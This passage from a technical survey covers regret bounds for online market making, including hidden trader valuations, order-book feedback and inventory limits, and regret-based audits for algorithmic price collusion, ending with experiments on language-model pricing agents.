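| WMT, 6 May | 8,887 | 929 | 694 | 761 | 785 | 235 |
| WMT, 7 May | 11,309 | 1,333 | 580 | 995 | 918 | 535 |
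| WMT, 8 May | 12,966 | 1,372 | 1,300 | 833 | 974 | 926 |
| WMT, 9 May | 10,431 | 2,415 | 2,330 | 1,883 | 1,991 | 1,654 |
| WMT, 10 May | 9,567 | 1,150 | 1,001 | 7 | 209 | 708 |
| Total | 278,496 | 17,636 | 16,104 | 7,445 | 9,374 | 7,630 |

The Hedge version made money in every run, and its total profit was 91% of what the best fixed spread for each run earned. It beat the best fixed spread in four runs: HPQ on 7, 8 and 10 May, and MSFT on 10 May. Its regret was negative in those runs because it could change spreads during the day. The best fixed spread for HPQ was 100 cents on 8 May and 40 cents the next day.

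This version fell well short of the best fixed spread in at least two runs, although Abernethy and Kale write that it did nearly as well as the best strategy in all of them. On Walmart on 7 May, it earned 580 cents, barely more than the uniform average, while the best fixed spread earned 1,333. On HPQ on 6 May, it earned 370 cents against 668 for the best fixed spread. Follow-the-leader and the perturbed leader earned more than it did in both runs.

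### What the theorem explains

For ten widths up to 100 cents and price moves of at most 1 cent, G is 201. Over 10,000 trades the regret bound is 13 × 201 × √(10,000 × ln 10), or about 397,000 cents. The best fixed spread never earned more than 2,415 cents in a day, so the theorem only limits the maker's shortfall to about 160 times the best day's profit. The maker's largest actual regret, 753 cents on Walmart, is less than a five-hundredth of the bound for that run.

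A 1-cent limit on price moves is also the most favourable assumption, since prices move in whole cents. With moves of up to 5 cents, the bound is about 2 million. If the maker considers only the five narrowest windows, the bound falls to about 18,000, still far too large. Profits grow in proportion to T and the bound only as √T, so the guarantee eventually becomes useful. If the best fixed spread kept earning what it did on Walmart on 9 May, its profit would exceed the bound after about 290 million trades, or more than a century of trading days like that one.

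The theorem doesn't predict the ranking of the algorithms either. The perturbed leader has a smaller bound than Hedge but earned less than half as much. It also earned less than follow-the-leader, which has no worst-case guarantee.

Another reason for caution is that Abernethy and Kale used larger learning rates in the experiment than in the theorem because these seemed to work better. They state that regret is still of order √T, but the constant of 13 applies to the smaller rates. With those, a strategy that steadily outearned another by a total of 1,000 cents over 10,000 trades would end up with only about 8% more weight. The algorithm with the 13G guarantee would therefore have behaved much like the uniform average, which earned less than half as much in total as the algorithm they tested.

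The theorem shows that a spread can in principle be learned despite the inventories, and a faster-learning version worked on fifteen price paths in the experiment. The profits probably came less from the learning than from the paths, which must have moved back and forth a lot compared with their net change.

### Fees, slippage and price impact

The model has no trading fees. A fee of 0.3 cents a share would take 0.6 cents from each matched pair, which is 30% of what S(1) earns on the pair but 0.6% of what S(100) earns. Fees would therefore lower profits and change which spread is best. The maker would also pay them on the market orders that adjust its inventory.

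In the model, those orders trade at the posted price, without *slippage*, the difference between the price a trader expects and the price it gets. Moving 10% of the weight from S(1) to S(100) can require an order for almost ten shares, and with a real market order the maker usually pays part of the spread it is trying to earn. The maker's limit orders also trade in the model whenever the price reaches them, but on a real exchange they wait in a queue behind earlier orders at the same price.

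Spooner and Savani (2018), in *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning*, tested an adapted Hedge version in a simulator that rebuilt the order books of ten European stocks from 2010 data and tracked queue positions. It lost money on average on eight of the ten, and its average holdings were between about 4,700 and 8,900 shares, against a limit of 10,000. Results varied so much from day to day that, over 40 test days, most of the average profits and losses are hard to distinguish from zero. Still, they do not resemble the original fifteen profitable runs out of fifteen, and Spooner and Savani suggest that the original results may not carry over to more realistic markets.

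Results on a larger sample look less favourable, even without these frictions. Xue, Du and Xu (2025), in *Adaptive Market Making with Inventory Constraints via Online Learning*, ran the Hedge version on 10,882 daily price paths of Chinese stocks from December 2022, with the same assumptions about fees and prices. It gained an average of 0.19 cents per trade, with a standard deviation of 1.44 cents across paths. It lost money on days with a strong trend in either direction. Versions with inventory limits earned slightly less overall but much more steadily.

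The assumption that the maker's trades don't affect the price is the hardest to drop, because the method depends on simulating what other spreads would have earned on the same price path. Abernethy and Kale concede that the assumption is strong if the maker provides most of the market's liquidity. It is plausible when the maker offers one share per cent, but then the best run earns only $24. Offering 1,000 shares per cent would raise that to about $24,000, and the regret bound to about $4 million, but orders of that size could well move the price. If they did, the comparator's simulated profit would differ from what it would actually have earned, and low regret would not imply low policy regret.

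The simulation also requires knowing which orders would have traded at every price. *Market Making without Regret* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2024) studies a maker that doesn't know this, because each trade depends on a trader's private valuation.

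## Market making when traders' valuations are hidden

In *Market Making without Regret*, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues assume that each trader has a private value for the asset and simply accepts or refuses the maker's prices. All prices and values lie between 0 and 1, and each round goes as follows:

1. The maker posts a bid and an ask, with the bid no higher than the ask.
2. A trader arrives. They sell one unit to the maker if their value is at most the bid, buy one unit if it is above the ask, and otherwise leave.
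3. The maker sees the market price and immediately closes its position at that price.

The maker earns the market price minus its bid after a purchase, and its ask minus the market price after a sale. It never carries inventory into the next round. This suits a maker that can trade the same asset on a second exchange with a narrower spread, or a closely related asset such as a futures contract.

Suppose the maker bids 0.48 and asks 0.52. A trader who values the asset at 0.60 buys at 0.52. The maker then buys the unit back at the market price of 0.50 and earns 0.02. The next trader knows that bad news is coming, values the asset at 0.41 and sells at 0.48. The market price falls to 0.40, and the maker loses 0.08, four times its profit on the first trade. With quotes of 0.45 and 0.55, the maker would earn 0.05 on the first trade and lose 0.05 on the second, but traders whose values lie between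 those prices would not trade.

### Quotes as distances from a reference price

The comparator is the best fixed bid and ask. If a stock climbs from $20 to $21 during the day, any fixed pair of dollar prices is wrong for most of the day. But Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues point out that the maker can measure prices and values from a reference value that it learns at the start of each round, such as the price of the last trade. A comparator that always bids 1 cent below the reference and asks 2 cents above it then follows the stock as it moves.

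This comparator still can't widen its spread when the market becomes volatile. The guarantee also scales with the range of distances from the reference. If quotes and market prices stay within 10 cents of the reference, one unit in the model is 20 cents, so a regret of 0.01 per round is 0.2 cents per share.

### One learner for each side

The maker's profit is the sum of two parts that involve separate prices. With bid b, ask a, trader's value V and market price M, these are:

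- M − b if V ≤ b
- a − M if V > a

The first part is a *first-price auction*, in which the winner pays their own bid. The maker wins the unit if its bid is at least V and learns only afterwards what the unit was worth. The second part is the posted-price problem, except that the seller learns the item's cost only after the sale.

The algorithm of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, M3, runs one learner for the auction and another for the pricing problem. The learners don't coordinate, so the proposed bid may be higher than the proposed ask, in which case M3 swaps the two prices. For example, if the auction learner proposes a bid of 0.55 and the pricing learner an ask of 0.45, M3 posts a bid of 0.45 and an ask of 0.55.

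| Trader's value | Trades at the proposed prices | Trades after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.45 | buys at 0.55 | buys at 0.45 |
| Between 0.45 and 0.55 | buys at 0.55 and sells at 0.45 | none |
| Above 0.55 | sells at 0.45 | sells at 0.55 |

The maker earns 0.10 more after the swap in every case, whatever the market price. It also learns which of the three ranges contains the trader's value, so each learner can work out what would have happened at its own price. The maker's regret is therefore at most the sum of the two learners' regrets.

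Each learner runs a bandit algorithm on a grid of about T^(1/3) prices, which gives regret of order T^(2/3), the same rate as for posted prices. Treating the bid and the ask as a single two-dimensional decision would give a worse rate, T^(3/4), with standard methods. For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and T^(3/4) is about 31,600.

The theorem's constant is as high as 102, so its bound is larger than T until T passes about a million. A maker who never trades has a regret of at most T, so the theorem guarantees nothing better over shorter horizons. Exp3 on the same two grids of 101 prices has a regret bound of about 142,000 for a million rounds. On the 20-cent scale, that is 2.8 cents per round, more than a typical maker hopes to earn on a share.

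### When a grid of prices is good enough

The grid works only if some pair of prices on it does nearly as well as the best possible pair. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that such a pair exists under either of two assumptions.

The first assumption is that traders' values are *smooth*, meaning that the probability of a value falling in a narrow range is at most a constant times the range's width. Moving a quote slightly therefore changes the outcome for only a few traders. Prices and values may otherwise change arbitrarily from round to round.

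The second assumption is that rounds are independent draws from the same distribution, and that the trader's value is independent of the market price. If the average market price is μ and a trader accepts bid b with probability F(b), the expected profit from bidding b is (μ − b)F(b). Rounding a good bid up to the next price on a 101-price grid never lowers F(b) and adds at most 0.01 to the price of each purchase.

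Independence guarantees that the extra sellers are no worse than the others. Without it, a bid of 0.49 might attract many traders who would refuse 0.48 and know that the price is about to fall.

### Why the rate can't be better than T^(2/3)

The lower bound holds even under both assumptions. In the construction, the market price is always between 0.875 and 1, so the maker wants only to buy. The traders' values follow a distribution for which every bid from 0.1875 to 0.75 earns exactly 1/8 on average. The environment then changes this distribution slightly so that bids in one narrow band earn about ε more.

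This resembles the lower bound for posted prices, but the maker has two ways to search for the band:

- It can bid inside a possible band and set its ask at 1. If the band is the wrong one, this loses only about ε per round, but it takes about 1/ε² rounds to check each one.
- It can put its bid and ask on either side of a possible band. A trader who refuses both prices must have a value inside the band, so about 1/ε rounds are enough. But the maker now sells to most of the other traders at a price far below the market, which loses a constant amount per round.

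With a million rounds, ε is about 0.01 and there are about 100 possible bands. The first method takes about 10,000 rounds per band and loses 0.01 per round, for a total loss of about 10,000 across all bands. The second takes about 100 rounds per band, or 10,000 in total, with a constant loss in each round. Not searching at all also loses about 10,000. A seller who posts prices can run the second kind of test with almost no loss by adding an option to the menu, but a market maker in this model can't. The constant in the lower bound is only 10^(−6), so the theorem is informative only about the rate.

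### Why learning fails without either assumption

If the trader's values are neither smoothly distributed nor independent of the market price, the maker's regret can grow linearly even when every round is drawn independently from the same distribution. For example, suppose that in each round, with equal probability, either the market price is 1 and the trader's value is 0.499, or the market price is 0 and the trader's value is 0.501.

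| Bid and ask | Market price 1, value 0.499 | Market price 0, value 0.501 | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.50 | buys, +0.50 | sells, +0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both 0.49 | sells, −0.51 | sells, +0.49 | −0.01 |
| Both 0.51 | buys, +0.49 | buys, −0.51 | −0.01 |
| 0.49 and 0.51 | no trade | no trade | 0 |

The traders are wrong every time, and a maker that quotes between their two values earns the most possible. But the two values can be much closer together than 0.499 and 0.501. In each round the maker learns only the market price, which is always 0 or 1, and which side of its quotes the trader's value was on. Across all possible observations, a deterministic algorithm can therefore post only finitely many prices in T rounds. The adversary puts the two values in a gap between those prices. The best fixed pair then earns about 1/2 per round, the algorithm earns about zero, and the regret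 is almost T/2.

This table lists the rates that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove. All are optimal up to constants.

| Prices and values over time | Assumes smooth values | Assumes values independent of the market price | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | no | no | T |
| Arbitrary | yes | no | T^(2/3) |
| Independent draws from one distribution | no | no | T |
| Independent draws from one distribution | yes | no | T^(2/3) |
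| Independent draws from one distribution | no | yes | T^(2/3) |
| Independent draws from one distribution | yes | yes | T^(2/3) |

A trader whose value is independent of the market price is uninformed. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues therefore see the difference between the third and fifth rows as support for practitioners' view that uninformed traders are good for market makers. In the hard example, however, the traders are worse than uninformed, and the maker's regret comes from missed profits rather than the usual worry of losses to better-informed traders.

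### What the order book adds

On many exchanges, a trader who doesn't accept the current quotes can leave a limit order that everyone can see in the *order book*. Maran and Restelli (2026), in *Online Market Making and the Value of Observing the Order Book*, therefore assume that the maker sees the trader's value whenever no trade occurs. If the maker quotes 0.40 and 0.60 and a trader with a value of 0.55 arrives, the maker earns nothing but learns the value exactly. If it had asked 0.50, it would have made a sale but learned only that the value was above 0.50. The assumption is somewhat generous, because a trader may place an order at a better price than the worst they would accept.

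Maran and Restelli also assume that traders' values are independent draws from one distribution, which need not be smooth. When market prices are independent draws with a fixed average too, their algorithm has regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. It works on a grid of about √T prices:

1. The maker starts with a bid of 0 and an ask of 1, so that it sees almost every trader's value.
2. After each round, it updates its estimates of the average market price and of the share of traders below each grid price, with a margin of error for each.
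3. It discards the lowest bids and the highest asks that can't be the best even on optimistic estimates.
4. It quotes the lowest remaining bid and the highest remaining ask.

Because the spread only narrows, every price still inside it was inside all the earlier spreads. The maker therefore knows whether each past trader's value was above or below that price, as if it had seen all the values. Its error after t rounds is of order 1/√t, up to logarithms, and these errors add up to order √T. For a million rounds and a probability of 99%, the main term of the bound is about 31,500.

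The same rate holds if market prices are correlated over time but keep returning to a fixed average, as long as the maker changes its quotes only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. But the constant can be about 20 times larger, which makes the bound about 650,000 for a million rounds.

If an oblivious adversary sets the market prices, their average may never settle, and a maker that has narrowed its spread may later need prices it discarded. Maran and Restelli have the maker quote 0 and 1 for roughly the first 25,000 of a million rounds, only to learn the distribution of traders' values. It then uses the best quotes for the average market price so far, plus a small random amount that keeps its choices from changing too much. The regret over T rounds is of order T^(2/3).

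### √T regret with arbitrary market prices

*Optimal Regret for Online Market Making with Limit Order Book* (Vischi, Stradi and Marchesi, 2026) lowered this to √T, up to logarithmic factors, in October, and also allowed the adversary to adapt to the maker's past quotes. The algorithm needs no separate learning period. It runs one Exp3-style learner for the bid and one for the ask, each on its own grid of about √T prices, and swaps their prices when necessary.

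After any round, the maker can work out what each grid price between its two quotes would have earned. If there was no trade, it knows the trader's value. If there was a trade, the value was outside the spread, so it was on the same side of every price inside. The learners therefore update all these prices at once, using importance weighting to divide each price's loss by the probability that the price was between the quotes. Adding a small constant to this probability keeps the loss estimates from becoming extremely large.

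For Exp3, the noise in the estimates added up to the number of actions. Here it is much smaller, because a price goes unobserved only if both learners draw prices on the same side of it. The median price of the two learners' combined distribution is between the quotes at least half the time. If only 1% of that distribution lies below a price, the maker observes it in as few as 2% of rounds, but the learners rarely play prices that far out. The total noise therefore grows with the logarithm of the grid size. For a million rounds, it is at most 28, compared with about 2,000 for two ordinary bandit learners on the same grids.

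### Why arbitrary values defeat even full feedback

Vischi and colleagues also show that if an adversary chooses both the market prices and the traders' values, it can force any algorithm to have an expected regret of at least T/6 over T rounds, even if the algorithm sees the trader's value after each round.

The adversary starts with the interval from 1/3 to 2/3. In each round it does the following:

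1. It divides the interval into three equal parts and keeps either the left or the right one, depending on a fair coin.
2. It tosses another coin. With heads, the trader's value is the lower end of the new interval and the market price is 1. With tails, the value is the upper end and the market price is 0.

Every interval contains all the later ones, so a comparator with both quotes inside the final interval always bids at least the lower end of the current interval and asks less than the upper end. It buys whenever the market price is 1, sells whenever the price is 0, and earns about 1/2 per round.

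The learner doesn't know which part of the interval will remain. In the first round, the trader's value is equally likely to be 1/3, 4/9, 5/9 or 2/3, and the market price is 1 for the first and third of these values and 0 for the others. If the learner sets both quotes at 0.5, it makes 0.5 in two cases and loses 0.5 in the other two. If it bids 1/3 and asks just under 2/3, it makes about 2/3 in two cases and doesn't trade in the others, for an average of about 1/3. No quotes average more than 1/3 in any round, so the learner falls behind the comparator by at least 1/6 per round on average. Seeing past values doesn't help because each coin toss is independent of the earlier ones.

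The combined results are as follows, without constants and logarithms.

| Market prices | Traders' values | Maker sees only trades | Maker sees the order book | Maker sees every value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, independent of values | Random | T^(2/3) | √T | √T |
| Arbitrary | Random | T^(2/3) if values are smooth | √T | √T |
| Arbitrary | Arbitrary | T | T | T |

Both linear lower bounds require the adversary to be able to set arbitrarily fine prices. In the last construction, the interval is about 10^(−10) wide after 20 rounds, but real exchanges have a minimum price step. If the maker quotes in whole cents over a range of 20 cents, it has 21 possible prices for each side. Two copies of Exp3 with the swap then have a regret guarantee against the best fixed pair of whole-cent quotes, for any sequence of prices and values. Over a million rounds, the regret bound is about 45,000, or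 0.9 cents per round on the 20-cent scale. If the maker sees every value, two copies of Hedge lower the bound to about 0.1 cents per round.

### Orders that wait for a buyer

In all these models, the maker's quotes expire at the end of the round. *Regret Bounds for Market Making with Persistent Orders* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2026) instead studies orders that stay open until they trade and that the maker can't cancel. An ask trades as soon as the price in one market reaches it, and the maker immediately buys the unit back at the price in a second market. The maker sees both prices after every round, so its only uncertainty is about future prices.

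The policy needs no tuning. If the latest price was 0.60 in the first market and 0.50 in the second, the maker asks slightly less than 0.60. In round 10 it gives up a tenth of the difference of 0.10 and asks 0.59, and in round 100 it asks 0.599. Against the best fixed ask, its regret is at most

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T) + V + 2W.

Here V is the sum, over all rounds, of how far the first market's price later rises above its current level, and W is the sum of the largest later change in the second market's price. The first term is only about 14 for a million rounds. With a different rule for how much to give up, the policy can also compete with the best ask of each round, but the first term grows to about 3,000.

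V and W can be very large, and lower bounds show that both are necessary. If the first market's price stays constant for 999,999 rounds and then rises by 0.01, V is about 10,000, because a maker that had always asked 0.01 more would have sold a million units in the last round. Even if both prices alternate between 0.50 and 0.51, V is about 5,000 and W about 10,000. The bound is then 0.025 per round, more than the 0.01 price swing. The guarantee is therefore most useful when prices settle or fall steadily in the first market.

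### Inventory limits without a market price

A market maker that can't close its positions at a known market price has to balance its purchases and sales over time. In Maran and colleagues' model, one buyer and one seller arrive each round, each with a hidden value, and the maker may trade with both, one or neither. The pairs of values are drawn independently from one unknown distribution. The maker must finish with no inventory and should hold little along the way.

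Suppose 30% of sellers accept a bid of 0.40 and 20% of buyers accept an ask of 0.60. A maker that always quotes these prices buys 0.1 units more than it sells per round, or 100,000 over a million rounds. If it instead bids 0.40 in a random two thirds of rounds and 0 in the rest, it buys and sells at the same rate and earns 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 per round. Maran and colleagues use this quantity, the spread times the smaller of the two trading probabilities, as their benchmark. It is at least as high as the profit of the best fixed pair of quotes that buys and sells equally often on average.

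If the market maker sees only which trades occur, it tests pairs of prices in blocks of rounds, with the same target for purchases as for sales in each block. Once it reaches the target on one side, it stops trading on that side for the rest of the block. Both the regret and the largest inventory are then of order T^(2/3). If the maker also sees the value of every buyer or seller who doesn't trade, both fall to order √T. For a million rounds, these rates are 10,000 and 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. They are lower when traders rarely accept the best quotes. If each side accepts them only 1% of the time, the 1,000 becomes 100. Finishing with zero inventory adds at most twice the largest inventory to the regret.

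A tighter limit on inventory means higher regret, even if the maker knows the distribution of values. Maran and colleagues prove that if inventory may never exceed T^β over T rounds, with β below 1/2, worst-case regret is at least of order T^(1−β). With a million rounds, a limit of 100 units implies regret of order 10,000, and a limit of 10 units implies 100,000. This is roughly because random purchases and sales usually don't balance exactly. A maker that keeps quoting one balanced pair of prices reaches a limit of C units about once every C² rounds and has to turn away about C trades each time, so it misses about T/C trades in total.

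In *bilateral trade*, a broker with no inventory matches one seller with one buyer, whose values are both hidden. The broker names a price to each, and the trade happens only if both accept. The usual goal is to maximise the gain from trade, which is the buyer's value minus the seller's, and regret is measured against the best single price for both sides. If an adversary chooses the values and the broker may never pay out more than it takes in on any trade, regret is linear. If the broker only has to break even over the whole game, the best rate is T^(3/4). Lunghi, Castiglioni and Marchesi (2025), in *Better Regret Rates in Bilateral Trade via Sublinear Budget Violation*, show that a total deficit of order T^(6/7) lowers this to T^(5/7), and that larger deficits don't help. For a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the broker would run a deficit of about 139,000 to lower its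 regret from 31,600 to 19,300. Ma, Song and Tong (2026), in *Optimal Online Learning in Bilateral Trade Through Interest*, prove that interest on the broker's own early profits can replace this subsidy if the rate per round is above T^(−20/21), or about two millionths for a million rounds. *Regret Bounds for Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (2026) shows that a broker maximising its own profit instead can achieve regret of order T^(2/3) against the best fixed pair of prices, the same rate as for a seller who posts prices to buyers alone.

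## Regret as a test of whether pricing algorithms collude

Besides using regret bounds to choose a pricing algorithm, people can use regret to judge an algorithm after a seller has run it. A competition authority can take the seller's price records, estimate how much more the seller could have earned with other prices, and ask whether an independent competitor would have passed up that profit.

The regret test responds to evidence that learning algorithms can reach high prices without any agreement. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and co-authors simulated sellers that ran Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, instructed only to maximise their own profit. The algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level. Arnoud den Boer and co-authors later argued that these simulations didn't show that such algorithms systematically learn to collude, and other researchers traced similar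 results to poor exploration. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) review this debate and propose a regret test in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*. They note that American courts now generally treat price collusion as illegal only if there was an explicit agreement, which two programs that never communicate don't have.

### Swap regret

Static regret, which this literature often calls external regret, is the difference between what the best fixed price would have earned and what the seller earned. *Swap regret*, also called *calibrated regret*, is the sum of such differences calculated separately for each price the seller used. For example, the difference for 0.66 covers only the rounds in which the seller posted 0.66, and the comparison is with the price that would have earned the most in those rounds.

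Hartline and colleagues give an example with two sellers, A and B, whose costs are 0.1 and 0.2. Each buyer's values for the two products are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the buyer buys whichever product leaves them better off, if either does. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55, but B charges 0.66. A can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66.

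| Seller A's prices | Profit per buyer |
|---|---|
| 0.30 for low-value buyers, 0.66 for others | 0.178 |
| 0.52 for everyone (the best single price) | 0.177 |
| 0.30 for low-value buyers, 0.52 for others | 0.197 |

A's static regret is slightly negative because its extra sales to low-value buyers more than offset the profit it gives up by not undercutting B. Its swap regret is 0.019 per buyer.

A seller can guarantee low swap regret whatever its rivals do. Blum and Mansour's method runs a separate low-regret algorithm for each price, and each algorithm handles the rounds in which the seller posts its price. According to Hartline, a version of this method has swap regret of at most 2√(KT ln K) over T rounds with K prices and full feedback. For ten prices and a million rounds, the bound is about 9,600, or 0.01 per round.

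### Which prices low regret allows

If every seller has vanishing static regret, the long-run frequencies of their price combinations approach a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, where no seller could gain by committing in advance to one fixed price. If every seller has vanishing swap regret, the frequencies approach a *correlated equilibrium*, where no seller could gain by changing its price even after learning which price it is about to post.

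Static regret and swap regret can differ greatly. Suppose two sellers of the same product have no costs, buyers pay up to 1, the cheaper seller gets every buyer, and ties split the buyers equally. In each round both sellers post the same random price, which is at least p with probability 0.368/p for any p between 0.368 and 1. The price averages 0.736, so each seller earns an average of 0.368 per round. A seller that instead always charged some price p in this range would win every buyer whenever the shared price was higher, and would earn at most p × 0.368/p = 0.368 on average, so neither seller has any static regret. But because the two prices always match, a seller that undercut each of its own prices by a cent would nearly double its profit, so its swap regret is about 0.36 per round.

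Maiti, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners*, prove that such high-price outcomes exist for every demand curve that falls or stays flat as the price rises. This theorem, for static regret, shows only that some low-regret algorithms can keep prices high, not what a particular algorithm will do. If both sellers have low swap regret, neither can earn more than it would by charging one price step above cost, which is 0.01 per round in the example with prices in cents.

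### The audit

Hartline and colleagues' audit needs three things for every round: the price the seller posted, the quantity it sold, and the probabilities from which it drew the price. It doesn't need the algorithm's code or the rivals' prices. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, relax a requirement that the seller give every price some chance in every round. In their version the auditor does the following:

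1. It estimates what each price would have sold in each round, using importance weighting as in Exp3.
2. For a price the seller had no chance of posting, it uses the estimate for the next lower price that the seller might have posted. If there is none, it assumes that everyone would have bought.
3. It computes the swap regret for every cost in a plausible range and keeps the lowest figure.
4. It adds a margin of error. The seller passes if the result is at most twice a target r.

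The assumption in step 2 is deliberately pessimistic, so the seller has to experiment to prove that its regret is low. Suppose a seller always charges 0.50 and sells to 40% of buyers. The auditor assumes that 0.95 would also have sold to 40%. This gives a regret of at least 0.18 per round whatever the seller's cost, so the seller fails even if 0.50 was the best price.

A seller that passes has shown that its prices were close to the best response to the market for some plausible cost. The result applies only to that run, so a seller that tosses a coin to choose between a collusive and a competitive program should pass if the coin picks the competitive one. Failing doesn't prove collusion, because a seller with a bad algorithm also has high regret. Hartline and colleagues consider it acceptable to fail such sellers, since good algorithms are readily available.

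### How much data the audit needs

With probability at least 1 − α, a seller passes if its pessimistic regret at its true cost is at most r, and fails if that regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost. This guarantee requires

T ≥ 2 ln(2K²/α) · (K · p_max / r)² · (1/π + 1)²

rounds, where K is the number of price levels, p_max is the highest price, and π is the smallest probability that the seller gives to any price it might post.

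Seller A's swap regret in the example above is 0.019, so the audit needs a target of about 0.01. With ten prices up to 1, 95% confidence and π = 0.01, the formula requires 169 billion rounds. A seller could reach that π by posting a random price in a tenth of rounds, but this could add up to 0.1 to its regret, ten times the target. With π = 0.001, the added regret is at most 0.01, but the audit needs about 17 trillion rounds. If the seller uses only a few prices, each with probability at least 0.2, 600 million rounds are enough, though the pessimistic assumption about its other prices may then make the seller fail the audit. These numbers of rounds are sufficient, but they are not proven minimums. Hartline and colleagues say that the method suits online markets with very frequent sales.

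### Unknown costs

The range of costs an auditor considers plausible can matter even more than the amount of data. The 2025 paper simulates two Q-learning sellers, again with costs of 0.1 and 0.2, for a million rounds. They usually settle on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive 0.50 and 0.55. The lower-cost seller's estimated regret is 0.012 at its true cost but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, it fails if the auditor knows its cost and passes if the auditor considers 0.3 plausible. Against a rival at 0.65, the best price is about 0.52 for a seller whose cost is 0.1, but about 0.59 for one whose cost is 0.25. An auditor therefore can't tell from the records alone whether a seller has low costs and charges too much or has high costs and prices competitively. The paper concludes that regulators would have to investigate which costs are reasonable in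 each market.

### Exploiting a low-regret learner

A rival can exploit an algorithm that has low static regret but high swap regret. Hartline's review gives a game between a learner and a strategist who knows how the learner works. Each cell shows the learner's payoff, then the strategist's.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist plays Up | 0.01, 0 | −1, −2 | 0, −2 |
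| Strategist plays Down | −1, 0 | 1, −2 | 0, 2 |

Over 1,000 rounds, the strategist plays Up 500 times and then Down 500 times. A learner that follows total past payoffs, as Hedge roughly does, settles on Left. After five rounds of Down, Left has lost its small lead and the learner moves to Right. Middle is now the best reply to Down, but its total payoff is −495, and it takes the rest of the game to catch up. The strategist earns 2 in each of about 495 rounds. If the strategist had to commit to one strategy, even a randomized one, and the learner gave its best reply, the strategist could earn at most 0 per round.

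The learner earns 0 in total and has no static regret, because no single action played in every round would have earned more. Its swap regret is 495, because it would have earned 495 more by playing Middle whenever it played Right. A low-swap-regret learner keeps a separate record for the rounds in which it plays Right, so it would learn this quickly.

The 2025 paper constructs a pricing version with steady demand and no private information. One seller steers the other, a learner such as Exp3, into high prices for a constant fraction of the game. Both sellers earn more than in any correlated equilibrium, but their static regret vanishes, so an audit based on static regret would pass them.

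### High prices without threats

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) raise an objection that also applies to swap regret. They show that high prices can emerge when one seller commits to any no-regret algorithm and the other chooses a pricing policy that earns at least as much as random pricing. This holds even if that policy can't react to prices.

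The earlier example with free production shows how this is possible. Suppose B draws its price from the same distribution as before, but independently of A. Every price from 0.37 to just under 1 then earns A about 0.37 per round. B can adjust the distribution very slightly so that the highest of these prices earns A the most, and A learns to charge about 0.99. B undercuts A in 63% of rounds and also earns about 0.37. Buyers pay 0.74 on average, although neither seller threatens the other and A's swap regret vanishes.

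Hartline and colleagues reply that B would fail the audit because, with A at 0.99, B could earn about 0.61 more per round by always charging 0.98. Results from Maiti and colleagues support this reply but also show its limits. In a market with two sellers, prices can stay high if only one of them has low swap regret. With three or more sellers, two with low swap regret are enough to drive prices down. The regulator therefore learns little about the price level from one seller's pass, and has to audit both sellers in a two-seller market.

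### Rivals' reactions

The audit also takes rivals' prices as given, the same simplification that made static regret misleading in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A seller may keep its price high because it expects a cut to start a price war. Such a seller can have low policy regret, which accounts for rivals' reactions, but it has high swap regret and fails the audit.

Hartline and colleagues intend this result. They regard it as collusion when sellers settle on outcomes in which they aren't best responding to each other's current prices, and they reject policy regret as a test because sellers that minimise it can do this. In a 1988 case, Judge Breyer asked how a court could order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions when it sets prices. Requiring sellers to pass the audit would amount to such an order, but Hartline and colleagues argue that the burden is reasonable because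 an algorithm can comply at little cost in profit.

### Collusion through shared randomness

The audit allows sellers' prices to be correlated, because competitors often respond to the same information. Hotels in a business district, for example, all know that demand is higher on weekdays. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how bidders in an auction could exploit this. By making the random parts of their bids move together, they can lower the auctioneer's revenue without changing the distribution of any one bidder's bids. If two bids are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, the higher one averages 2/3 when the bids are independent and 1/2 when they are identical.

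Bidders that run on the same language model may do this without intending to. Xu and colleagues tested 20 models, each with three prompts. After they removed the effect of public information, bids from two copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.053, compared with 0.0001 for bids from different models.

Coordinated bidders have some swap regret, but so do honest bidders with noisy bids. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, coordination never raised regret above that of honest bidders, so a threshold high enough for honest bidders to pass also let coordinated bidders pass. Xu and colleagues haven't proved this in general, and it depends on honest bids containing enough noise.

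### Measured regret of pricing agents

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) measured the regret of a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, that set prices in a simulated market. Two sellers offered the same product, which cost them 0.10 per unit. Buyers would pay up to 0.36, and the seller with the lower price sold all 1,000 units. Every 25 rounds, Gemini read a summary of its results and chose probabilities for 21 possible prices. It played ten games of 2,000 rounds against each of four learning algorithms, including Exp3 and a bandit version of Blum and Mansour's method.

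The language model earned 71–72% of the two sellers' combined profit. Its static regret over the whole game averaged 33,867 profit units less than its opponent's, or about 17 units per round, which is 6.5% of the 260 that a monopolist would earn. It gained this advantage mainly by undercutting opponents that were still exploring. Exp3, for example, picked a random price in 30% of rounds. Most pairs of standard algorithms end up near the competitive price, but pairs without full feedback need a median of about 640,000 rounds to settle there. The model's lower regret therefore reflects fast adaptation in a short game and does not guarantee low regret in the long run. Bichler and colleagues built an algorithm to imitate the model, and its regret can grow linearly against some price sequences.

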